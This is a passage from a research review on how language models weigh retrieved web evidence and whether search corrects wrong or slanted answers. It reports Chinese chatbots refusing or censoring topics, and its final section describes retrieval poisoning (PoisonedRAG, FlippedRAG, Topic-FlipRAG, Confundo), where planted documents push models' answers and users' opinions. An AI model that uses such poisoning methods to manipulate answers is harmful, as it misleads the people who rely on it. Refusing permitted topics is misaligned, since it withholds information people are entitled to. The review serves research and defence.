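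On logic problems, the models often rejected wrong answers when asked to check them, but adopted 93 to 100 percent of those same answers when they were presented as outside evidence. A model could check these short problems itself, but it can check much less of an article about employment effects, so it has to rely on signs of the article's reliability.

### Relevance, references and tone

In an early test with real web pages, the cue that most influenced a model's answers had little to do with reliability. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected paragraphs for and against contested claims, such as the claim that aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph from each side, in both orders, and recorded which one its answer matched. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the answer matched it.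 The test of Llama 2 used 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

Paragraphs that closely resembled the question won more often with every model except GPT-4. To test whether relevance was the cause, the researchers had Claude Instant edit the paragraphs that answered "yes", and compared the results with a trivial edit that added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding a statement at the start that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or information, or changing how confident or objective the text sounded, had a neutral or negative effect.

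By the Bayesian standard, the effect of the opening sentence is a mistake. Anyone can put that sentence in front of a false paragraph as easily as a true one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Ignoring the references is easier to defend, because a reference that an editing program has just inserted does not make a paragraph more reliable. The experiment left out publication dates and web addresses, and its instructions limited the models to the supplied text, so it couldn't show whether they would use better evidence about the source well.

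When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate single paragraphs from 1 to 5 for convincingness, the ratings had little relation to which paragraphs won. All five models date from 2023, and GPT-4's choices showed no correlation with resemblance, which is a reason not to assume that later models depend on it as heavily.

Statistics and quotations have a better-documented effect on how much of a page appears in an answer. *GEO*, a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, found that adding either to a page could increase its visibility. But a page can be prominent in an answer without determining the answer's conclusion, so this is not direct evidence of deference.

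### Authority, reputation and track record

Newer experiments tell the model where each claim comes from. For *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) wrote 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions of invented people, buildings and events, so the models could not answer from memory. They attributed each description to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media account and measured how the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

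All 13 open-weight models preferred information with a named source to information without one. The overall order of preference was government, then newspapers, then people and social media accounts, and 11 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, although they had little basis for deciding between the descriptions.

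Preferring a government registry is sensible for a date of birth, but much less sensible for a political dispute in which the government has an interest. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can come under outside control. Their experiment covers only plain facts, so it doesn't show whether models keep this preference on political questions.

A real publisher's name can affect how a model judges a news story. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 mostly small models pairs of stories with the same content under different outlets' names, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets, and models with strong preferences tended to share them. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly did not work.

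Some reliance on reputation is reasonable, since a report is more likely to be accurate if it comes from an outlet that checks its stories. It is harder to justify preferences that change with how the prompt describes the same source. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in only 53 percent when it gave the organisation's X handle. Models also weighed an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding year. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit name recognition by imitating a trusted brand.

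These preferences can also look like a political lean. When models chose among left, centre and right coverage of the same events on the news site AllSides, their choices depended largely on the outlet rather than the content. A model that often picks left-leaning articles may therefore be favouring familiar publishers, though readers still get a slanted selection of news.

A source's record of being right is better evidence than its name. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models fictional disputes between two sources. One source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. They then swapped the two records, changing nothing else. In a choice between two possibilities, a source that is right half the time adds no information, so a Bayesian would always side with the better source. Swapping the records should therefore change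 how often a given source is chosen by 100 percentage points.

The table shows how often six of the models named the source with the better record, in percent, and how much each of three changes affected their choices, in percentage points. The last column gives the size of the effect regardless of direction.

| Model | Named the better source | Track records swapped | Time of the event | Order in the prompt |
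|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 25.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 68.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 52.3 | 43.7 |

All six models could almost always identify the source with the better record, but that record had little effect on the answers GPT-5.4 and Qwen chose. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap between checking and use on logic problems. Asking a chatbot whether a website is reliable is therefore a poor test of whether the website's reliability will affect the chatbot's answer.

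The order of two reports in the prompt affected Qwen almost as much as the time of an event did. Time is a legitimate cue when a fact can change, but order carries no such information. GPT-6 Sol responded strongly to time and hardly at all to order, so not all current models share this weakness. The scenarios were fictional and spelled out the sources' records, which search results almost never do.

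### Copies and confirmations

Search results often contain the same report several times. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that at least 18.9 percent had a near-copy at another outlet. In a labelled sample, most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or syndicated material. A reader who counts outlets could easily mistake copies of one investigation for separate investigations.

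The researchers then showed four models false claims about invented people. The claims appeared in one report, in three identical reports from different invented outlets, or in three differently worded ones. A fourth version added a note that the identical reports were reprints of a single wire story. The table shows the percentage of the 80 false claims that each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three wordings |
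|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

If copies add no evidence, the second and third columns should match the first. For Llama and phi4 they differ greatly, and the note made no significant difference to either model. The variety of outlets explains part of the effect. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent. Both models also accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three.

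Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. Without the note, its rise from 64 to 76 percent was not statistically significant. With the note, it accepted none of the claims, even though three reprints are still as much evidence as one report. It seems to have treated a shared source as evidence against the claim. This gave the right answers here because every claim in the table was false, but it would also lead the model to reject a true story that many newspapers had taken from the same agency.

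Schuster and colleagues tested the effects of repeated text and agreement between sources separately. They gave models a description attributed to a government agency and a conflicting one attributed to social media. Showing the social media description twice, under two different accounts, moved the models' preferences towards it by an average of 34 points. Showing it twice under the same account moved them by 30 points, while showing it once with both accounts named above it moved them by only 6. The models evidently responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of accounts. Instructing them to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

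Some of the newest models can discount dependent evidence almost perfectly when the prompt describes the dependence exactly. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) asked models to estimate the probability of a hidden yes-or-no fact. Two sources each supplied three reports, and each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between the errors in one source's reports.

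If a claim starts at even odds, three agreeing reports from one source should raise its probability to 86 percent when their errors are independent, 74 percent when the correlation is 0.3, and 65 percent when the second and third reports add nothing to the first. Across 2,976 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 missed the exact probability twice and GPT-6.1 Sol missed it once. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, counted three fully dependent reports as about 2.9 independent ones, which would make it about 86 percent sure when it should be 65 percent sure.

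Real search results don't come with correlation figures. When the researchers described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact probability in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Some of that decline was unavoidable, because the prompt no longer contained all the information needed for an exact match. The experiment still shows that the two models can do the calculation, but not that they can work out from a page of search results that five articles depend on one press release.

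Zhang and colleagues also found that models could discount copies when the prompt traced each report to its origin. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5 27B's choices by 2.0 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report changed them by 5.7 points. A second speaker's report from a separate observation changed them by 58.7 points.

Dependence between research papers is harder to see because they differ in wording and sometimes in content. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models with several medical papers from the same clinical trial. The models gave the papers too much credit as separate evidence, even when they recognised that the papers shared a trial. The paper also cites an experiment, GroupQA, in which paraphrased repetition could be more persuasive than distinct supporting documents. Several news reports about one minimum-wage study could have the same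 effect, although neither experiment tested that.

### How the user's belief reaches the search

A model can weigh its documents well and still answer poorly if the search returned a poor selection. A user's beliefs can affect that selection by influencing how they word the question.

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 claims on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. The researchers took the claims from fact-checkers' articles and reworded them so that a search would be less likely to return those same articles. They gave each claim in six versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat, using the assistants' ordinary web interfaces with search switched on. The user was a fact-checker who wanted to verify the claim in three versions, and someone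 who believed it and wanted confirmation in the other three.

They classified the cited websites mainly with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news outlets. They then used Llama 3.3 70B to split each answer into factual statements and check whether the cited pages supported them. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Assistant | Non-credible sources, fact-checker | Non-credible sources, believer | Statements supported by a cited source | Statements supported by a credible source |
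|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 2.7 | 82.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity | 0.8 | 0.6 | 86.0 | 81.1 |
| Qwen Chat | 1.0 | 1.1 | 74.1 | 71.6 |

The believer's wording made little difference. The largest increase, for GPT-4o, was less than one percentage point, and the confidence intervals for the two roles overlap for every assistant. This may be partly because search engines return many of the same pages for a claim and its denial, as Wan and colleagues found when they searched for each separately. Fact-checkers had also already debunked the claims put to the assistants, and about nine in ten conversations with each OpenAI model cited at least one fact-checking site. Wording may have more effect on a new rumour that no fact-checker has covered.

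Although the averages were low, about 15 percent of conversations with the two OpenAI models included at least one disinformation site, compared with about 4 percent for Perplexity and Qwen Chat. One reason is that GPT-5 cited more sources, an average of 20 per conversation compared with six for Perplexity. The problem was worst on the war in Ukraine, where the assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources. Roughly three quarters of those had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda.

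An answer can match its citations and still be unreliable if the cited sources are bad. When Qwen Chat cited at least one non-credible source, such sources supported about 60 percent of the factual statements in its answer. This figure comes closer to measuring deference than the averages do, because one bad source could supply much of the answer. However, Vykopal and colleagues didn't score whether the answers endorsed or rejected the false claims, and an assistant may cite a propaganda site to rebut it.

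Subtracting one of the last two columns from the other doesn't give the share of statements that depend on weak sources, because many websites had no rating and the researchers checked the two kinds of support separately. For Qwen Chat's health answers, support from credible sources was higher than support from any source, which should be impossible if both figures share a denominator.

GPT-5 switched on a longer reasoning mode in 58 of its 600 conversations. Credible sites made up 85.8 percent of its rated sources in those conversations and 69.8 percent in the rest. Because the mode switched on automatically, the difference may be due to the claims discussed in those conversations rather than the longer reasoning.

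People don't always choose better sources than language models do. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared the notes that people and language models wrote to correct posts on X. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the models' sources averaged 3.48 and the people's 3.21.

### What developers ask for

Developers' published rules are clearest about instructions in retrieved text. OpenAI's Model Spec gives web pages and other tool outputs no authority by default, so the model should treat an instruction in a web page as information about the page. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in 2026, applies the same rule to documents and search results.

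The guidance leaves more to the model's judgement when retrieved text makes claims than when it gives instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites and to reasonably trust established tools that show no sign of a fault. Under the Model Spec, models should fairly describe significant views, particularly those supported by reliable sources. Neither document specifies how much a source of a given quality should change an answer, so a page with no authority to instruct the model can still strongly influence what it reports as true.

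More detailed rules can help at least some models. Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts about each source in an organised record and added a principle for weighing them. The effect of swapping the sources' track records rose from 1 to 64 points in Qwen3.5 27B and from 5 to 65 in Qwen3.6 27B. The smaller Qwen3.5 9B hardly changed.

A simple rule can also make a good model worse. Shao and colleagues told models to count only the earliest report from each source. The rule brought Haiku 5.5's estimates closer to the correct probabilities when reports from the same source were fully dependent. But when the reports had independent errors, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whose estimates had been almost perfect without the rule, followed it exactly and discarded useful evidence.

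## Whether search corrects a wrong or slanted answer

A model that follows retrieved documents too readily can still become more accurate with search, as long as the documents are right more often than its trained answers. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same task with and without search.

### Political claims with and without search

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to rate about 6,100 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. The models used PolitiFact's six-point scale, which runs from "True" to "Pants on fire". The researchers scored the replies with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six labels, where 1 means perfect agreement with PolitiFact.

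Without documents, the nine standard models scored between 0.14 and 0.32. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored between 0.27 and 0.38. These scores understate how well the models could tell true claims from false ones, because an answer of "False" lost marks where PolitiFact had chosen "Pants on fire", the label for false claims that are also ridiculous. In an older test that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 was nearly 70 percent accurate when the only options were true and false.

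The researchers also tested four models with web search. Separately, they built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave models the summaries that most resembled each claim. The table shows the macro F1 scores, with six summaries per claim.

| Model | No documents | Web search | Summaries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
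| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The summaries raised F1 by an average of 233 percent across all models and settings. The increase is large partly because the starting scores were low. Llama 3.2 11B improved by as much as 351 percent but still reached only 0.66, while OpenAI's o1 improved by 142 percent and reached 0.91.

By the same measure, web search raised GPT-4o's score by about 190 percent and GPT-4o mini's by about 150 percent, but lowered the two Gemini scores by about 15 percent. DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from search moderate, which is fair for the average, but search alone gave GPT-4o almost four fifths of the improvement that the summaries did. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page, so they may have made little use of search. OpenAI's search versions are separate models, so other differences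 in training may explain part of their gain.

The summaries made the task easy because each one ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six retrieved for 98 percent of the claims, so a model usually had only to recognise it and copy the verdict, which the researchers used as the correct answer. Even with this help, Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.38. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by their access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. The experiment supports the claim about access but hardly tests the claim about reasoning, because a model can copy a verdict without weighing any evidence. Removing the verdicts and leaving the evidence would have tested reasoning better.

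Web search had some of the same advantage. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46 percent of its replies. Most of the claims were old enough for fact-checks to be online already, so the experiment shows that search can find an existing correction, but not that it can correct a new rumour. The sites the OpenAI models cited were mostly reliable but tended to have left-leaning audiences, judging by who had shared them on Twitter. Search can therefore correct a factual error and still give the user a politically uneven set of sources.

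Search also helps less when a model is already more accurate than the search results. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* tested search engines and language models on 150 questions. The search engines answered 50 to 70 percent correctly, while the models answered about 80 percent correctly without any documents. Retrieval mainly helped the smaller models.

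### What searching does to users' beliefs

People used search engines to check doubtful stories long before they used chatbots, and the evidence on whether this works is not encouraging. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, with or without searching online first, and professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. In every experiment, searching made people more likely to believe a false or misleading article, by 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points.

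In one experiment, participants judged an article, searched, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 percent changed their answer to true, while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. Searching also often raised belief in true articles, particularly those from low-quality outlets, so part of the effect may come from people finding any coverage that seems to confirm a story.

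The fifth experiment recorded participants' Google results. Searchers were more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched if at least 10 percent of their results were unreliable news sites, but not if they saw only very reliable sites. The researchers did not assign the results at random, so people who got poor results may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the idea of a *data void*, a topic on which reliable sources are scarce and searches return mostly poor ones.

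Searching with the wording of a false story can lead people into a data void. One article warned of an "engineered famine" caused by COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. When participants searched for "engineered famine", 63 percent of their queries returned at least one unreliable site. Queries that used "famine" without "engineered" returned none. A chatbot that rewrites its user's question could avoid such sites by dropping "engineered", but could retrieve them if it copies the word into its query.

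A follow-up by Kylan Rutherford and colleagues at New York University compared Google with Perplexity, an "answer engine" that searches the web and writes a reply. In Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, Rutherford explains that Perplexity also increased belief in misinformation when there was a data void, but much less than Google did. There was almost no increase among people who used Perplexity effectively.

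This suggests that the model filtered out some of the bad material in its search results, but not enough to reduce belief below its level without searching. The result for effective users is weaker evidence because they may have been more careful to begin with. Many of the Perplexity users also checked Google, which makes the comparison less clear. Rutherford gives no effect sizes in the interview.

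NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found a similar pattern in current chatbots. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They compared the replies with the first page of results from four search engines. The chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than the search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results left it unchallenged more often than the links below them did.

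The scoring favored the search engines, because a page of links passed if even one relevant result didn't repeat the falsehood. The results therefore understate the chatbots' advantage. But NPR didn't test the chatbots with search switched off, so some of their success may have come from training.

### Chinese media in the training data and the index

A search is less likely to expose an error if the publishers of the training data also dominate the search index. Chinese-language models and searches are a likely example, because Waight and colleagues found state-scripted articles in training data, and a search can also return articles from the outlets that published them.

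Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, describe a NewsGuard audit that tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. They report results for two kinds of ordinary prompt, a neutral question about the claim and a question that assumed it was true. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 24 percent of English answers and 33 percent of Mandarin answers.

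One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. The French company Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence for this when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin it said the claim was true and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Mistral told NewsGuard that the chatbot relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones.

NewsGuard doesn't state whether search was on for every chatbot, but it was clearly on for some. DeepSeek's answer about the petition cited a May 2026 article from the Chinese site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and Copilot cited a December 2025 article from a fake news site run by Chinese state media employees. The Mandarin answers cited Sputnik's Chinese sites nine times, while no English answer cited Sputnik.

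Lin and Blachez attribute the gap between the languages to the sources and systems that the chatbots rely on. These citations make that plausible, but without a second run with search off, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from training rather than the search results.

The audit is also small. Each chatbot gave 20 answers to ordinary prompts in each language, so Meta AI's increase from 10 to 25 percent means five false answers instead of two. Three of the 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English. The subject of the claim mattered at least as much as the language. Chatbots repeated claims about Taiwan 35 percent of the time and claims about the West 20 percent. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media cover little local news from Taiwan and Chinese state media fill the gap, which would be a data void in either language.

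### Why shared errors are hard to correct

A second source is a useful check on the first only if it tends to be wrong about different things. Let *m* be the share of yes-or-no claims on which a model's trained answer is wrong, *d* the share on which its retrieved documents are wrong, and *ρ* the correlation between the two kinds of error. A correlation of zero means that the errors are unrelated. The share of claims on which both are wrong is then:

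both wrong = *md* + *ρ* × √(*m*(1 − *m*) × *d*(1 − *d*))

Suppose the model and the documents are each wrong on 30 percent of claims. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 9 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong on about 26 percent. A model that chose the right side in every disagreement would still get all of those claims wrong.

Correlated errors would also leave fewer disagreements to alert the model to a mistake. The documents contradict the model on 42 percent of claims when their errors are unrelated, but on only about 8 percent when the correlation is 0.8. Agreement also becomes weaker evidence that the answer is right. When the documents agree with the model, the chance that both are wrong is about 16 percent with unrelated errors and 28 percent with a correlation of 0.8, which is barely better than either source alone. Since the accuracy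 formula used earlier covers only conflicts, a test made up of conflicts would miss most of this problem.

A model that simply follows its documents is wrong 30 percent of the time in both cases. Search doesn't improve its accuracy, and when the correlation is high, the model also appears to have independent support for its mistakes.

NewsGuard's audits don't measure this correlation, but a study of less political questions offers indirect evidence of shared errors. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs, many about health, to test three search engines, three language models without retrieval and three AI summaries built on search. All nine systems did worse when the correct answer was "no".

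Users who took the first definite answer in the search results would be right on more than 88 percent of the questions whose correct answer is "yes", but on only 32 to 45 percent of those whose correct answer is "no". Without retrieval, the models scored above 77 percent on the "yes" questions and below 65 percent on the "no" questions. A model that leans towards "yes" is therefore likely to find search results that lean the same way. Liu and colleagues don't establish that the models and search engines failed on the same questions.

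The nine systems were right between 73 and 79 percent of the time when they gave a definite answer. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 69 percent on the full set. The AI summaries had access to the web, but their definite answers were no more accurate than those of the models alone.

### Why documents don't fix a refusal

NewsGuard's second audit, published in August 2026, compared seven Chinese chatbots with ten Western ones. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that the Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53 percent of the time and the Western ones 24 percent. They attribute the gap mainly to refusals. According to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots fail the pro-China misinformation test*, the Chinese chatbots declined to respond 24 percent of the time and the Western ones 0.5 percent.

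If NewsGuard counted every refusal as a failure, refusals account for 23.5 points of the 29-point gap between the two groups. Among the questions they answered, the Chinese chatbots still failed more often, about 38 percent of the time compared with about 24 percent for the Western ones.

NewsGuard's public summary doesn't say whether search was on, so the audit can't show that the chatbots refused despite having good documents. The fall in the fail rate from 60 to 53 percent isn't a reliable sign of improvement either, because the audit a year earlier tested only five Chinese chatbots (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025, *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*).

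A model that has learned to avoid a subject may refuse to discuss it even when retrieval supplies the information. It may refuse before it writes a query, so no search takes place. If it does search, a page about the subject may trigger the same refusal as the question. The company may also run a filter outside the model that blocks the reply, whatever the search finds.

Chinese chatbots seem to have restrictions of both kinds. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes real-time censorship in three of them, even with test accounts set to New York. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* describes Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as having no memory of Tiananmen Square. A search could fill a gap in memory, but only if the model would write about what the search found.

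Documents sometimes lead a model to answer questions it had refused, as a side effect, as they did for Claude Opus 4 and Gemma 2 9B on political questions. But those models had been reluctant to choose between two opinions, which is different from being barred from discussing a subject. To remove such a ban, the developer would have to change the model's training or the filter.

### When search is likely to help

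Search can correct an answer only if someone has published a reliable account of the disputed point. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones sparse. Waiting sometimes solves this, since Rutherford expects reliable outlets to cover a major story within hours. Reliable coverage of lesser stories may take much longer or never appear, because nobody fact-checks most false claims. When Aslett and colleagues repeated their experiment three to six months after the articles appeared, searching still raised belief in the false ones by 6.6 points.

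Shared errors are less of a problem if the system searches beyond the media that shaped the user's question. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised the only source debunking a particular conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. A chatbot asked the Mandarin question about Taiwan's petition could also search in English, but this would only partly help, because Lin and Blachez found false answers in English too. Publishing a correction may also help when models are trained, since Wack and other researchers found that training on fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers.

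The model must also recognise when its search has failed. DeVerna and colleagues let their models answer that there was not enough information, and counted this as correct when the matching summary was not retrieved. The models often gave a verdict anyway. The database lacked the right document for only about 3 percent of claims, whereas a new rumour on the open web may have no such document.

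## Planting documents in the index to change answers

Poor documents can turn up in a search by accident, but people publish some of them to change the answers of systems that retrieve them. Doing this deliberately is called *retrieval poisoning*. The attacker doesn't have to break into the model or the search engine. Publishing a web page, editing a wiki article or adding a file to a company's shared store may be enough.

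### What a planted document has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who picks a question and a false answer to it, such as "Tim Cook" for who runs OpenAI. The attacker can add a few texts to the index but can't read the rest of it or access the model. In one version the attacker also has a copy of the retriever, but this made little difference to the results.

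A planted text must meet two conditions. The retriever has to rank it high enough to reach the context, and the model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. For a single document, the chance of success is therefore:

success = *r* × *g*

Here *r* is the chance that the system retrieves the document, and *g* is the chance that the document then changes the answer. Zou and colleagues found that meeting only one of these conditions is not enough. On one set of questions, texts written only to match the question filled every place in the search results, but the model gave the attacker's answer 3 percent of the time. Texts written to support the false answer, but not adjusted for the retriever, filled about half the places and produced that answer 69 percent of the time.

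Most experiments on false statements and one-sided arguments measure only *g*, because the researchers put the documents straight into the context. Poisoning experiments usually put the documents straight into the index, where they compete with other documents but don't have to get past a search engine's spam filters or its preference for established sites. Suppose an attack changes half of all answers when the system always retrieves the planted page. If a real search engine ranked the page high enough to be retrieved in only one search out of twenty, the attack would change 2.5 percent of answers.

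### Wrong answers to factual questions

Zou and colleagues attacked 100 questions with short factual answers in each of three collections, which held 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and added five texts meant to produce that answer. Without knowledge of the retriever, they got Google's PaLM 2 to give the chosen wrong answer to 91 to 99 percent of the questions, depending on the collection. Across eight models, including GPT-4, the range was 88 to 99 percent.

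The five planted texts made up less than 0.0002 percent of even the smallest collection, but that figure overstates the attack's power because the system retrieved only the five passages that best matched each question. In the smallest collection, about 96 percent of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model seldom received the correct answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) similarly objects that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved.

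The models are now old, but Jeripity Venkata's results with a single false sentence suggest that newer ones may be no harder to fool once a false document reaches them.

Shifting opinion on the open web is harder than planting a wrong name in a fixed collection. Zou and colleagues knew the exact wording of each question, but users can ask about the minimum wage in countless ways. Their texts were also short enough for the index to store whole. Many systems split long pages into passages, which can separate a planted claim from the words that would get it retrieved. They counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, but an answer about the minimum wage can repeat an attacker's argument and still reject it. The web also already holds many pages on both sides of the issue.

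*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the first two of these obstacles matter. The test system split documents into passages of 128 tokens and read the best three. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the most successful of four earlier attacks made Llama 3 8B give the attacker's chosen wrong answer 54 percent of the time. Rephrasing the questions reduced the success of the earlier attacks by a further 40 to 50 percent. The paper's own attack, which was trained to cope with both obstacles, succeeded 88 percent of the time, and rephrasing reduced its success by only 7 percent. Splitting pages and varied wording therefore protect a system against older attacks, but not necessarily against an attacker who expects them.

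Opinions may be an easier target than facts in one respect, because no fact check can settle a question such as whether abortion should be legal. A system can check and correct a false claim about OpenAI's chief executive, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FlippedRAG*.

### Moving answers on contested questions

FlippedRAG makes small changes to existing documents that already support the attacker's side, so that the retriever ranks them higher. Chen and colleagues tested it on 30 topics from ProCon, the debate site that also supplied MillStone's arguments. The index held about 500,000 documents, and the system used the top three. The researchers altered three to ten documents per topic. Three open models from 2023 and 2024 generated the answers: Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and Mixtral 8x7B.

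In tests of FlippedRAG, answers moved towards the attacker's side on 30 to 57 percent of topics, depending on the model, the retriever and the side. A move from opposition to neutrality counted. Some of these moves were probably due to chance, since asking the unpoisoned system the same question twice produced a move on 7 to 10 percent of topics. FlippedRAG's technique caused only part of the effect. With Llama 3, passages that a language model had written for the attacker's side, with no changes to improve their ranking, moved answers that way on 37 to 40 percent of topics, compared with at least 53 percent for FlippedRAG under the same conditions.

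A ProCon topic has about 30 passages on average, so the researchers altered between a tenth and a third of the passages on a typical topic, even though ten documents are only 0.002 percent of the index. The attack weakened only slightly when they enlarged the index from 2,000 to 100,000 documents. But the extra documents came from a general web collection, so probably few of them discussed the topics under attack. Adding hundreds of competing articles on the same topics would have imitated the open web better.

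FlippedRAG targets one question per topic. In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to affect the answers to every question a user might ask about a topic, such as whether binge-watching is addictive or relaxing. They had GPT-4o write 40 questions for each ProCon topic and removed near-duplicates. For each topic they altered the five documents least relevant to the questions, which made the attack harder. If their topics also averaged about 30 passages, this was about one passage in six. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B generated each answer from three documents.

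The researchers scored each answer as 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral or 2 for supporting. After the attack, the scores differed from the original ones by an average of 0.49. Even without an attack, scores differed by about 0.24 from one run to the next, which leaves a net effect of about 0.25, equivalent to one answer in four moving a single step, such as from neutral to supporting. The measure ignores direction, so an answer that moved away from the attacker's side would also raise it. The retrieved documents did shift toward the attacker's side, whose share of the top three results rose by 22 to 26 percentage points with the most vulnerable retriever.

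Gong and colleagues also tested whether the altered answers changed people's views. They had 54 college students question either the clean or the poisoned system for three rounds per topic, then rate their views from 0 (strongly opposed) to 1 (strongly in favour). On whether people should become vegetarian, the average was 0.45 in the clean group and 0.61 in the group whose system gave answers favouring it. On whether humans should colonise space, the average was 0.76 in the clean group and 0.59 in the group whose system gave answers opposing it. The researchers describe these differences as shifts of more than 16 percent.

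Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 54 people and three topics, using a scale from 1 to 7. The group that used the poisoned system was 0.67 points more favourable to genetically modified organisms, 0.89 points less favourable to corporate income tax and 2.04 points less favourable to medical aid in dying. These differences are 11, 15 and 34 percent of the scale's six-point range. Their average matches the 20 percent shift the researchers report, but medical aid in dying accounts for more than half of it.

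Both experiments compare the opinions of two groups of 27 people after they used a system. Some of the difference could come from views the groups already held, and the results don't show how long any change lasted.

Hu and colleagues' attack needed the fewest documents, with one planted text for each ProCon question. They tried to make the system's answers negative. Poisoning raised the share of negative answers from 6 to 60 percent for Qwen3 8B, and results for Llama 3 8B were similar. In one example, a two-sided answer about whether AI benefits humanity became an answer that it does not. The large influence of one planted passage among three is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that most of the change in a model's lean came with the first document.

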